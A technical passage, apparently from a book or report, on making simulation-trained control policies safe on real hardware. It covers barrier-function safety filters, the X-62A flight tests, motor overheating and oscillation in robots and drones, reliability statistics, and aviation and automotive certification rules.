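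The decision module has to act before a limit is broken. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, when no controller can prevent the crash. A state is recoverable if the backup can take over there and keep the plant within its limits from then on.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) works this out for a wheeled robot whose backup simply brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with deceleration a, it needs a distance of

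v² / (2a)

A robot moving at 4 metres per second and decelerating at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.4 metres between checks, so the module should switch at 4.4 metres from an obstacle. The usual rule in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) is similar, in that it shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the state can move in one time step.

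This calculation depends on how well the robot can brake, regardless of how good the learned policy is. On a wet floor that limits deceleration to 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 5.3 metres to stop. If it starts braking 4 metres from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at 2 metres per second.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe a case in which a backup of this kind saved a life. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system would do the same if a learned policy were flying, because it only needs to predict where the aircraft is going.

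### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Switching to a backup takes all control away from the policy, often when a small correction would do. A safety filter instead passes on the permitted command closest to the one the policy requested:

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² over all permitted u

Many filters decide what is permitted with a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. A command is permitted if it satisfies the barrier condition

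dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h never drops below h(0)e^(−αt), so a plant that starts inside the safe region stays there.

Suppose the state x must stay below 1 and changes according to

x′ = u + d

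where u is the command and d a disturbance that the filter cannot measure. Take h = 1 − x and α = 2. Then dh/dt = −u − d, and the barrier condition becomes u + d ≤ 2(1 − x). The designer assumes that d never exceeds D, so the filter permits

u ≤ 2(1 − x) − D

Now let D be 0.5, and suppose that the policy's command always exceeds what the filter permits. With no disturbance, x settles at 0.75, which leaves a quarter of the allowed range unused. With a disturbance of 0.5, x settles exactly at the limit. If the true disturbance is 0.7, 0.2 more than assumed, then x′ = 2(1 − x) + 0.2 and x settles at 1.1, outside the limit, even though the filter is working as designed.

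A safety layer therefore has its own reality gap, which a learned policy may expose more often than a human would. If the reward is highest near the limit, the policy will spend most of its time at the edge of what the filter allows, so even a small error in D will cause frequent violations.

Raising α from 2 to 10 would cut the overshoot from 0.1 to 0.02. But close to the limit, the filter acts as a feedback controller with gain α, and a high gain makes it sensitive to delay. A delay of 0.16 seconds is enough to cause growing oscillations when α is 10, compared with 0.79 seconds when α is 2. A simpler remedy is to set the filter's limit at 0.9, although this reduces performance somewhat further.

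The actuator must also be able to carry out the filter's commands. At x = 1, the filter in the example requires u to be −0.5 or lower. If the actuator cannot go below −0.3, no available command satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer holds.

### The F-16 filter tests

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter based on barrier functions on the X-62A in September 2024. The filter passed all 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot was in command throughout and deliberately tried to break the limits.

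Their filter avoids the actuator problem by using a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can actually fly, a level turn of 180 degrees. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began that turn now, and takes h to be, roughly, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h))

where β sets how close to the limit the filter begins to act. At the limit λ is 1, and the backup has full control. The mixture is not the smallest possible change to the pilot's command, but it takes less computing and leaves the pilot some control until the limit is very near.

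The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and did not cross a virtual boundary even when the pilot turned hard towards it. The team limited g-force more simply, by keeping the commanded value between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured g-force still exceeded these limits by fractions of a g. The filter models the actuators as a simple lag, which never overshoots, but the real actuators are more complicated. This reality gap in the filter's own model was harmless at 4 g, since the student in the 2016 incident had been turning at nearly 9 g, but the same overshoot could matter at a structural limit.

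The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because control passed rapidly between the pilot and the filter. In some tests the aircraft lost speed quickly. The filter did not control speed, and the team suggests adding limits on the angle of the nose and wings to prevent these losses.

Passing all 14 tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and the team chose the test points. The trials also tested the filter with a pilot rather than a learned policy. A pilot who tries to break the limits is a demanding test, but a policy can change its commands much faster and may not have been trained with the filter.

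The closest test with a learned policy took place only in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a barrier filter around a policy trained by reinforcement learning, using a model of the X-62A fitted to flight data. The filter relied on a simpler model, and the researchers had to tune its parameters to prevent violations. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the school tested new safety rules for autonomous aircraft in April 2026, but gives no results.

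### When a backup helps

A backup can prevent an accident only if it detects the fault in time, takes over while the state is still recoverable, and does not suffer from the same fault.

How much time there is depends on the plant. Consider an unstable plant whose deviation grows at a rate g, with an actuator of limited strength. Beyond a certain deviation, even full force cannot bring the plant back. Suppose the plant is halfway to that point when a faulty policy starts to push the wrong way with full force. The time left is

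ln(4/3) / g

or 2.9 milliseconds for g = 100 per second. For the tallest plasma at the TCV tokamak, where g was about 1,400, it is 0.2 milliseconds, which is two command steps. Detection, switching and the backup's own delay all have to fit into that time. In a data centre whose cold aisle is 3 °C below its limit and warms by half a degree a minute, the operator has six minutes.

Shared faults are harder to rule out. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if the policy and the backup run on one computer, an operating system crash can stop both. Sha proposes building the trusted controller into separate hardware to prevent this. A shared sensor is just as dangerous. For example, a filter that used the same magnetic readings as the policy on the DIII-D tokamak would not have detected the suspected offset in those readings. The policy and the filter may also share a model. If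 the filter predicts the plant's motion with the simulator used to train the policy, its predictions will be wrong wherever the policy learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

Even a few faults shared by the policy and its backup can cancel most of the backup's benefit. Suppose a policy fails dangerously once in 100 hours, and the backup misses one failure in 1,000. If the two are independent, an accident happens about once in 100,000 hours. If 5 per cent of the policy's failures come from a sensor fault that also blinds the backup, an accident happens about once in 2,000 hours. Giving the backup a separate sensor could lower that rate, but improving the backup in other ways would hardly change it. Hobbs and colleagues call such safety layers run time assurance, for which aviation has its own standards. They say these layers do not remove the need for some confidence in the policy itself.

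### Plants that can stop and plants that cannot

The backup's task is easiest when the equipment can quickly reach a safe state and stay there. A robot arm can usually brake and hold its position. A cooling plant can go back to its old controller, but it cannot switch off, because the servers would overheat. On such equipment, a fault in the policy mostly just reduces production as long as the detector and the fallback work, and engineers can test the detector and the fallback as often as they like.

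An aircraft in flight has no state in which it can stay safe indefinitely, because even in level flight it must eventually land. On the X-62A, the safety pilot is responsible for landing. Policies that had matured partly on the X-62A later flew the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. With nobody on board, the backup system has to return and land the aircraft itself or keep it under control until someone on the ground can do so.

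In a large tokamak, the backup has to bring the plasma current down in a controlled way, because an abrupt end to the plasma is the accident it should prevent. The tokamak trials put a policy in control only for short windows, but a plasma can become unrecoverable well within one. A nuclear reactor still produces heat after its chain reaction stops, so its cooling has to keep working.

For plants like these, engineers need to know that the backup can take over from whatever state the policy leaves the plant in. Tests that start from calm conditions provide little evidence of this. Engineers could learn more by interrupting the policy at its most extreme states, first in simulation and then, within safe margins, on the plant, and counting how often the backup recovers.

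## Reported failures on physical hardware

When a policy fails on a machine, engineers see a symptom, such as a hot motor or a shaking arm, and must work back to its cause. Symptoms in the fusion trials included power supplies that stuck at zero current and vertical control that worsened as the plasma current ramped down. Robots and drones have shown several others. A diagnosis is most convincing when engineers have measured the suspected cause directly, added it to training, and found that the fault disappeared.

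### Overheating motors

*Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a walking robot version of Disney's animated snowman. The robot has a heavy head on a slim neck, with small neck actuators under a costume. In one test, it looked up and slowly turned its head from side to side. The actuator that tilts the neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to protect the actuator.

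Ordinary robot simulators calculate forces and motion but not temperature, so a simulated motor can hold a high torque indefinitely. In a real motor, heating grows roughly with the square of the torque. Designers often add a small torque penalty to the reward, but it is the same whether the motor is cold or about to burn out. With Müller and colleagues' weights, holding a torque of 3 newton-metres lowers the reward by 0.009 points per step, while letting one neck joint sag by a degree lowers it by 0.012. If only these two terms counted, the policy would get a higher reward by keeping the head up, however hot the motor became.

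The team fitted a thermal model to 20 minutes of recordings. If T is the actuator's temperature in °C and τ its torque, then

T′ = −0.038 (T − 43.9) + 0.377 τ²

per second. By this model, a steady 3 newton-metres would take the actuator from 44 °C past 100 °C in about 26 seconds, on its way to 133 °C. On ten minutes of new recordings, the model's average error was 1.9 °C.

Adding temperature to the simulator and penalizing only the final overheating would probably not have been enough. At 50 commands a second and a common discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 40 seconds away counts for about two billionths of its value. The team therefore adapted the barrier condition used in safety filters and penalized any violation of

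T′ ≤ 0.312 (80 − T)

The actuator is allowed to warm by up to about 3 °C a second at 70 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. The penalty therefore applies early enough for the policy to respond. The policy also received the temperatures as inputs.

The new policy used less torque well before the limit, and near 80 °C it moved the head closer to level, where holding the head takes less effort. In a one-hour run, the actuator settled at about 77 °C. The average joint error was then about 8 degrees, so the robot stayed cool partly by following the animation less closely.

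In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot carrying 3 kilograms at 1 metre per second. With an ordinary policy, the front-left knee motor overheated and the robot stopped after about 7 minutes. With a policy trained using a temperature penalty, the robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out, and every motor stayed below 60 °C.

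Their thermal model also included heat transfer between neighbouring motors. A 20-second training run is too short to change a motor's temperature much, so the program started the motors at random temperatures, some already above the limit.

The team compared the two policies in simulation, with a heavier, lopsided load, to find out how the new one reduced heating. The new policy took more frequent steps and held the body higher and at a steeper angle, so the same joint torque produced more upward force. A cooler gait was therefore already possible, but the ordinary reward did little to favor it.

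These diagnoses are the best supported of those described here, because both teams measured the temperatures and then prevented the overheating. Neither team tested a simpler remedy, such as a larger ordinary torque penalty. Qian and colleagues also tested outdoors and could not start both policies at the same motor temperatures, though this seems unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 20 minutes.

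### Too little torque for a wide gap

The evidence is weaker for KLEIYN, an 18-kilogram four-legged robot that climbs between two facing walls by pressing its feet against both. In *KLEIYN*, Yoneda, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2025) trained it in simulation on gaps of 900 to 1,100 millimetres. The simulated robot climbed at 750 and 1,100 millimetres. The real robot climbed at 800, 900 and 1,000 millimetres but failed at 1,050 because it lacked torque. It also dropped faster than the simulated robot whenever it lifted its legs.

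Yoneda and colleagues think the simulator probably misrepresented the motors' torque and the friction. They did not test either explanation, and it is hard to tell from the symptom which one is responsible. In their sizing calculation, each foot supports a quarter of a 20-kilogram robot, or 49 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the foot must press against the wall with 61 newtons to avoid slipping. With a coefficient of 0.6, it must press with 82. The more slippery wall therefore requires a third more force from the legs, which can make a working motor seem too weak.

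The real feet often slipped, which suggests that the simulated friction was wrong. But the motors also overheated and sometimes shut down, and a hot motor may deliver less torque. The team varied the foot friction between 0.7 and 0.95 in training, along with the masses of the robot's parts. They do not mention varying motor strength, which Qian and colleagues changed by up to 20 per cent either way. Measuring the motors on a test bench and dragging a foot across the plywood would show which value was wrong.

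### An aircraft with slow telemetry

A simulator with good physics can still supply the policy with readings at the wrong rate. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, built a small aircraft that intercepts other drones. A detection program finds the target in the camera image, a Kalman filter estimates its position and speed, and the policy turns that estimate into throttle and control-surface commands. The policy trained with 40 to 50 readings a second, but earlier flights supplied only 10 to 20. The team describes matching the two rates as one of the keys to successful transfer.

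Control theory makes an effect of telemetry rate plausible. If each reading stays in use until the next one arrives, it is on average half an interval old, which is 10 milliseconds at 50 readings a second and 50 milliseconds at 10. For an aircraft that wobbles twice a second, those delays are phase lags of 7 and 36 degrees. Peng and colleagues found that training with a fixed time between commands was similarly harmful in experiments with a robot arm. However, van Hamersveld and colleagues do not report a flight comparison in which only the telemetry rate changed, so the size of its effect is unknown.

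Another input that caused trouble was the time since the start of the engagement. This time was always short in training, but on the aircraft the program ran continuously while a pilot switched its authority on and off. The clock soon passed any value in the training data, and the policy behaved unpredictably. The team removed the input, which the task did not need.

Failures in the first flights were hard to interpret because either the policy or the detection program could have caused them. To rule out detection errors, the team tested the policy on the real aircraft with a virtual target. A script calculated where a target at given coordinates would appear in the camera image and passed the result to the same Kalman filter.

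| Target | Attempts | Result | Left uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 passes through the target | Why one attempt turned away about 70 metres out |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 within 3 metres, 2 near misses, 2 aborted | Whether bad position estimates caused both aborts |
| Real aircraft | 6 | 3 that the team counts as interceptions | How close the two aircraft came |

The stationary tests showed that the policy could steer the real aircraft to a target, although the pilot had switched it off just before two of the five passes. In the failed attempt, the policy reduced the throttle for some time. It does the same in simulation after losing the target, so the filter probably produced a bad estimate. The team could not confirm this because they had not logged the filter's estimates on that flight.

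The tests with a real target also had missing data, because the target's flight log became corrupted 17 seconds after launch. The team estimated distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres for the three interceptions from the target's apparent size in video frames. The aircraft probably came closer than that, especially in the last two. Still, these results are less certain than those with the virtual targets, where an interception meant coming within 3 metres. In another attempt, the policy chased what was probably a bird or a different aircraft; its training had included missed detections but no false detections.

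After the flights, the team discovered that the training simulator had mixed up two coordinate systems, which made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy had still intercepted targets, so a successful flight is poor evidence that the simulator was right. A project that never rechecks its code could easily miss a fault like this.

### Shaking motors

Koch and colleagues built Neuroflight, which trains policies in simulation to control how fast a racing drone rotates. The policies gave smooth commands in simulation. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one of dozens was controllable on the drone, and that even that one sent the motors rapidly oscillating commands that heated them and drained the battery.

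Mysore's team kept the improved simulator physics but changed the reward, the policy's inputs and the simulated pilot's commands. The table shows the average error in rotation speed and the current drawn in flight. The simulated and real manoeuvres may have differed, so comparisons are fair only within each column.

| Controller | Error in simulation | Error in flight | Current in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
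| Tuned PID | 11.4°/s | 5.0°/s | 8.1 A |
| Best Neuroflight policy | 7.3°/s | 5.2°/s | 22.9 A |
| Policies with the new training | 6.8°/s | 4.2°/s | 5.9 A |

The Neuroflight policy followed the pilot's commands almost as accurately as the PID controller but drew nearly three times the current. Tracking error does not show this fault, even when measured in flight, and the study gives no simulated current for comparison.

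Mysore and colleagues blame the old reward, which added up five terms on vastly different scales. In a sum, a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another. Suppose one policy scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.1 for smoothness, and another scores 0.5 for both. The first policy is jerky but has the higher average, 0.55 compared with 0.5. The new reward uses the geometric mean, which for two terms is the square root of their product. Under it, the balanced policy scores higher, 0.5 compared with 0.32.

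This diagnosis is reasonable, but the team didn't test it in isolation because they changed several things at once. They also stopped training early because longer training improved the simulated score but often made the real flights worse.

The same group then showed that a policy can learn to oscillate even without a reality gap. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy problem with no noise or complicated dynamics, in which the ideal command equals the error. The learned policies still behaved much like a switch, pushing hard one way and then the other.

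Their remedy adds two penalties directly to the policy's training objective:

J − λ₁ |π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)| − λ₂ |π(s) − π(s̄)|

One penalty applies to large changes between successive commands, and a second applies to different commands in nearly identical states, so that a little sensor noise cannot produce a large reaction. On a drone, the two penalties reduced power consumption by almost 80 per cent compared with Neuroflight. In some simulated tasks, the smoother policies were slower to reach their goals.

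*Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) uses the same method on a small aeroplane. It notes that switching rapidly between extremes may be the best strategy in the simulator, but that the resulting high currents wear out real actuators. As with heat, training does not discourage wear if neither the simulator nor the reward includes it.

Shaking alone does not identify the cause. The stiff Franka arm probably shook because its policy reacted to motion that the simulator lacked. The interceptor's rudder swung back and forth in simulation as well as in flight, so a reality gap cannot fully explain the swings. Van Hamersveld and colleagues found that the swings grew with the estimated distance to the target, even when they supplied a false distance. They tested and rejected two explanations, that the swings helped the camera judge distance and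 that they slowed the aircraft, and did not find the cause.

### What the published record leaves out

A single well-diagnosed case can show that a failure mechanism exists. The Olaf test showed that a policy trained without temperature may not keep its motors cool. But a case report cannot show how often such failures happen, because that requires knowing how many policies people tried. Mysore and colleagues give a rough figure of one controllable policy out of dozens for Neuroflight. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained more than 120 policies but discuss only the one that intercepted targets in real flight. Their account is enough to judge that policy, but an operator who has to retrain after every overhaul also needs to know how often the training works.

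Selective publication makes transfer methods look more reliable than they are. Suppose 100 teams try the same transfer method, and it works for 50 of them. If nine in ten successes are published but only one in ten failures, readers will find 45 successes and 5 failures, and the method will appear to work 90 per cent of the time.

Published successes may also rest on very little evidence. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025) reviewed learned robot controllers that had worked outside simulation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, and found that many papers described only one real-world trial. At the 95 per cent confidence level, one success rules out only success rates below 5 per cent. The survey deliberately focuses on successes, so it cannot provide a failure rate.

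The published failures are probably a biased sample too. The papers that describe the overheating and the shaking drones also offer fixes, which gave the researchers a good reason to report the problems. KLEIYN's unrepaired failure takes up a few lines in a paper about successful climbing. An exception is OpenAI's retest of its robot hand, in which an old policy did far worse than before.

There is even less evidence from industry. None of the cooling and process-plant trials described earlier traces a failure to a particular simulator error, and several of those controllers learned from plant data without a simulator. Mulayim and colleagues, who were not selling a controller, reported that the occupants of their test house were cold, whereas Yokogawa, which sells one, reports a trial with essentially no human intervention. These accounts cannot show whether serious failures are rare in industry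 or companies just don't disclose them.

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues trained a general-purpose AI model to move a robot's grippers one position at a time. They did all the robot training in simulation, then tested the model on a real two-armed robot it had never controlled. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, compared with 7 for a version with less training and none for the original model.

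The paper lists all 90 trials, with the result, the number of moves and the reason for each failure. The best model ran out of moves six times, left the blocks unaligned three times, knocked an object over twice and let a tennis ball roll away once. The less-trained version twice stopped automatically in an unsafe position, which an operator would want to know but which wouldn't appear in a success rate.

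The best model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 77 per cent, even if the trials were independent. They were not quite independent, because each object appeared twice and some objects were much harder than others. No model picked up the air pump or the brush. Leaving out those two objects would have raised the best model's success rate from 60 to 69 per cent, and nobody outside the team could have noticed without the full list.

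The reasons given for failures are still mostly symptoms rather than causes. The air pump fell over in all six attempts, perhaps because the models misjudged its position. The arm's controller may also have contributed, since the team warns that a poor controller can move an arm abruptly and miss the requested position. To tell these explanations apart, engineers would need a log of the positions the model requested and the positions the gripper reached.

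## What aviation, automotive and nuclear regulators ask for

Before approving a controller, a regulator needs to know how often it will fail dangerously over years of use. For the most hazardous equipment, the tolerable failure rate is too low for trials to measure, so regulators also examine how engineers developed the controller, what protects the equipment if the controller fails, and how the operator will monitor it after approval. They wrote most of their rules for conventional systems rather than neural networks, and their newer guidance on machine learning has only begun to cover reinforcement learning.

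### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). The 95 per cent upper limit on λ is the rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

The 2,000-hour cooling trial in China therefore supports a failure rate no higher than about 0.0015 per hour, or 13 failures a year of continuous running. For large airliners, regulators expect catastrophic failures no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously or 342 years for a thousand. One failure during a test of T hours would raise the upper limit on the hourly failure rate from 3/T to 4.7/T.

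*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no statistical method avoids this problem. Extrapolating from the falling number of failures as engineers fix bugs still takes far too much testing. Combining two programs doesn't solve the problem either. If a controller fails once in 10,000 hours and its backup misses one failure in 100,000, accidents happen once in a billion hours, provided the two fail independently. Engineers could test each figure separately, but a direct test of independence would again take billions of hours.

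A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, a controller that has run for T hours without failing has a chance of T/(T + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 2,000 hours without failure, the chance of another year without one is only 19 per cent. The starting assumption is pessimistic for a well-designed controller, but anyone who wants a more optimistic one needs evidence for it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that scientific grounds support only fairly modest claims about software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

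All these figures apply only to one unchanged controller, operating in conditions like those in which it will later be used. Strictly speaking, retraining the policy resets T to zero.

### What simulated hours add

A simulator can run for billions of hours, but it can only reveal failures whose causes it includes. Let λ₁ be the rate of failures that would also occur in the simulator and λ₂ the rate of those that would not. After N simulated and T real hours without a failure, λ₁ is at most about 3/N, but λ₂ could be as high as about 3/T because only the real hours count towards its limit. With 3 billion simulated hours and 2,000 real ones, the limit on the total rate is still about 0.0015 per hour. Lowering it further requires an argument, based on evidence about the simulator, that λ₂ is small.

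A credible simulator saves the most time when it is used to test dangerous situations. Suppose an aircraft meets a severe gust once in 10,000 hours. A policy that survives 3,000 simulated gusts without failing probably fails in no more than one in 1,000, so gusts should cause at most one failure in 10 million flight hours. Simulating ordinary flight would take 30 million hours to include as many gusts. The estimate holds only if engineers know how often severe gusts occur and the simulated gusts are as varied and violent as real ones. It also leaves out dangers that nobody thought to simulate.

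### Why aviation software rules fit neural networks poorly

Aviation regulators ask manufacturers to follow a disciplined development process for flight software, rather than to measure its failure rate. The process becomes stricter as the possible harm increases. The usual standard is DO-178C, which both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. A hazard analysis gives each piece of software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through C for major effects and D for minor ones, to E for no effect on safety.

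Engineers write requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and test the code against it. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, because untested code may contain behaviour that isn't in the requirements.

A neural network's code is a short routine that multiplies and adds, and its behaviour depends on the weights. No engineer can point to the weights that implement a rule such as "never exceed 4 g". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. Full coverage therefore does not rule out a dangerous command on the next input.

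Reinforcement learning makes the mismatch worse. In supervised learning, each training example has a correct answer, so engineers can inspect the examples and measure the errors. For a policy trained in a simulator, they have no correct commands to compare its output with, only a reward summed over many steps, and training may reduce safety in exchange for a higher score elsewhere. The training data are the states the policy visited in the simulator, so checking that the data represent real operation largely means checking the simulator's fidelity in those states.

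### EASA's guidance and proposals

EASA asks for "learning assurance", a set of checks on the data, the training and the trained network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the manufacturer must test the network on independent data, show that it tolerates noise, and give an upper bound on how much worse it can do on new inputs. The manufacturer must also show that the network behaves no worse on the aircraft's hardware than it did on the training computer. The bound for new inputs may be the hardest requirement for a simulation-trained policy to meet, judging by how loose the bounds from the simulation lemma are.

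The training software needs formal qualification only if the manufacturer relies on it as evidence, for example by counting simulated tests towards approval. A team could therefore train in a rough simulator without proving its accuracy, as long as it verified the finished policy by other means.

EASA sorts AI systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. Its 2024 concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA proposed a new issue that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and it took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Both papers are guidance, but EASA uses them to write special conditions for the approval of particular projects.

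The formal rules are less advanced. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). This first proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that a second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The AI Act is binding law, but only parts of it apply so far. It will take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which was updated in October 2026.

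For now, EASA accepts only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and only in items below development assurance levels A and B. It does not relax its requirements just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a plan with no binding requirements. The FAA intends to use existing rules wherever they work, begin with low-risk applications, and write new methods for individual projects. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which the designer fixes before use, from "learning" AI, which adapts during operation. Early approvals will cover only learned AI.

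The distinction between frozen and adaptive controllers is less clear for a policy with memory. OpenAI's robot-hand policy, for example, adapted to the hand it was controlling even though its weights were frozen. Approval tests for such a policy would have to cover different histories of sensor readings as well as different current readings.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early FAA project at Collins Aerospace. A small neural network recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a program that needs much more computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the network is at design assurance level D. The company and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that the network meets the rules. This was an easy case because the older program can supply the correct answer for any input.

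The FAA wants evidence about both the finished network and the process that produced it. It asks for the network's expected error, the confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, the completeness of its data, and how closely its output matches the expected output. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, someone would first have to define the expected output.

### A standard without reinforcement learning

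The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, that both regulators could accept, much as they accept DO-178C. The draft described in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) covers only networks trained offline by supervised learning, up to level C. The committee had about 1,800 comments to address after the first SAE ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

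This standard would not cover the policy that controlled plasmas at the TCV tokamak, even if a failure had only minor effects, because the policy was trained with reinforcement learning. The committee intends to cover that method in a second issue.

Another approach is to limit what the learned controller can do. ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard last revised in 2021, covers run-time assurance, meaning safety layers like the X-62A's. The safety argument then depends mainly on the safety layer, which engineers can develop by conventional methods.

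ARP4754, aviation's guideline for developing whole systems, already gives some credit for this kind of independence. If a function's failure would be catastrophic, one part can be at level A and an independent second part as low as level C. In principle, a conventional backup could be the level A part and a learned controller the level C part. The manufacturer would have to show that no shared sensor, computer or model could cause both to fail. If the controller were trained by reinforcement learning, the manufacturer would also need a way to meet level C, and the draft standard does not offer one.

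### Automated driving

The car industry has separate standards for systems that break and systems that work as designed but are not good enough. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera network mistaking a white lorry for the sky. Most reality-gap failures fall under ISO 21448, because the policy is working as it was trained to.

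ISO 21448 divides driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level and search for unknown ones, for example by driving on public roads or simulating varied situations. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for the AI parts of a vehicle, including their data and how they are monitored in use. Both documents are voluntary, although a manufacturer may cite them when seeking approval.

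Binding rules for driverless cars are further along than those for learned flight controllers. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is numbered 185 in amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Such regulations normally take effect about six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, so this one is unlikely to be binding before early 2027.

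The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on roads, and keep monitoring their vehicles after sale. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle can drive safely. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation's advocacy director calls the two regulations a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

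### How an authority checks a simulator

The European Union has had its own binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. They let a manufacturer use simulation as evidence if it can show that the simulator is credible, an approach that UN guidance shares. In simplified form, the assessment goes as follows:

1. The manufacturer describes the simulator, its assumptions and known limits, and the tests for which it will use it.
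2. It works out how much depends on the results. A simulator that replaces track tests of emergency braking needs a fuller assessment than one that only helps engineers choose which track tests to run.
3. It records the software versions, the origin of the data, and the training and experience of the people who run the simulator.
4. It checks the code and the numerical errors, and varies the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most. This is verification, which shows that the simulator solves its equations properly.
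5. It chooses what to measure, sets the largest acceptable error, and compares simulated with physical tests. This is validation, which shows that the equations describe the real vehicle. It can cover the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately, but also has to cover the whole simulator.
6. It estimates the remaining uncertainty and allows for it when judging simulated results.
7. The authority examines this evidence and can ask for further tests.

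Suppose a simulated car travelling at 20 metres per second starts to brake after 0.2 seconds and decelerates at 8 metres per second squared. It stops in 29.0 metres. The real car starts to brake after 0.3 seconds and decelerates at 7.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 32.7 metres. If the manufacturer has set a limit of 1 metre on the error in stopping distance, the simulator fails because its error is 3.7 metres.

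An engineer could make the simulated and real stopping distances match by raising the simulated delay to 0.38 seconds, without changing the simulated brakes. But at 35 metres per second, the simulated car would then stop in 90.0 metres and the real one in 92.2. The simulator would fail again, so the validation tests need to include speeds that the engineer did not use for fitting.

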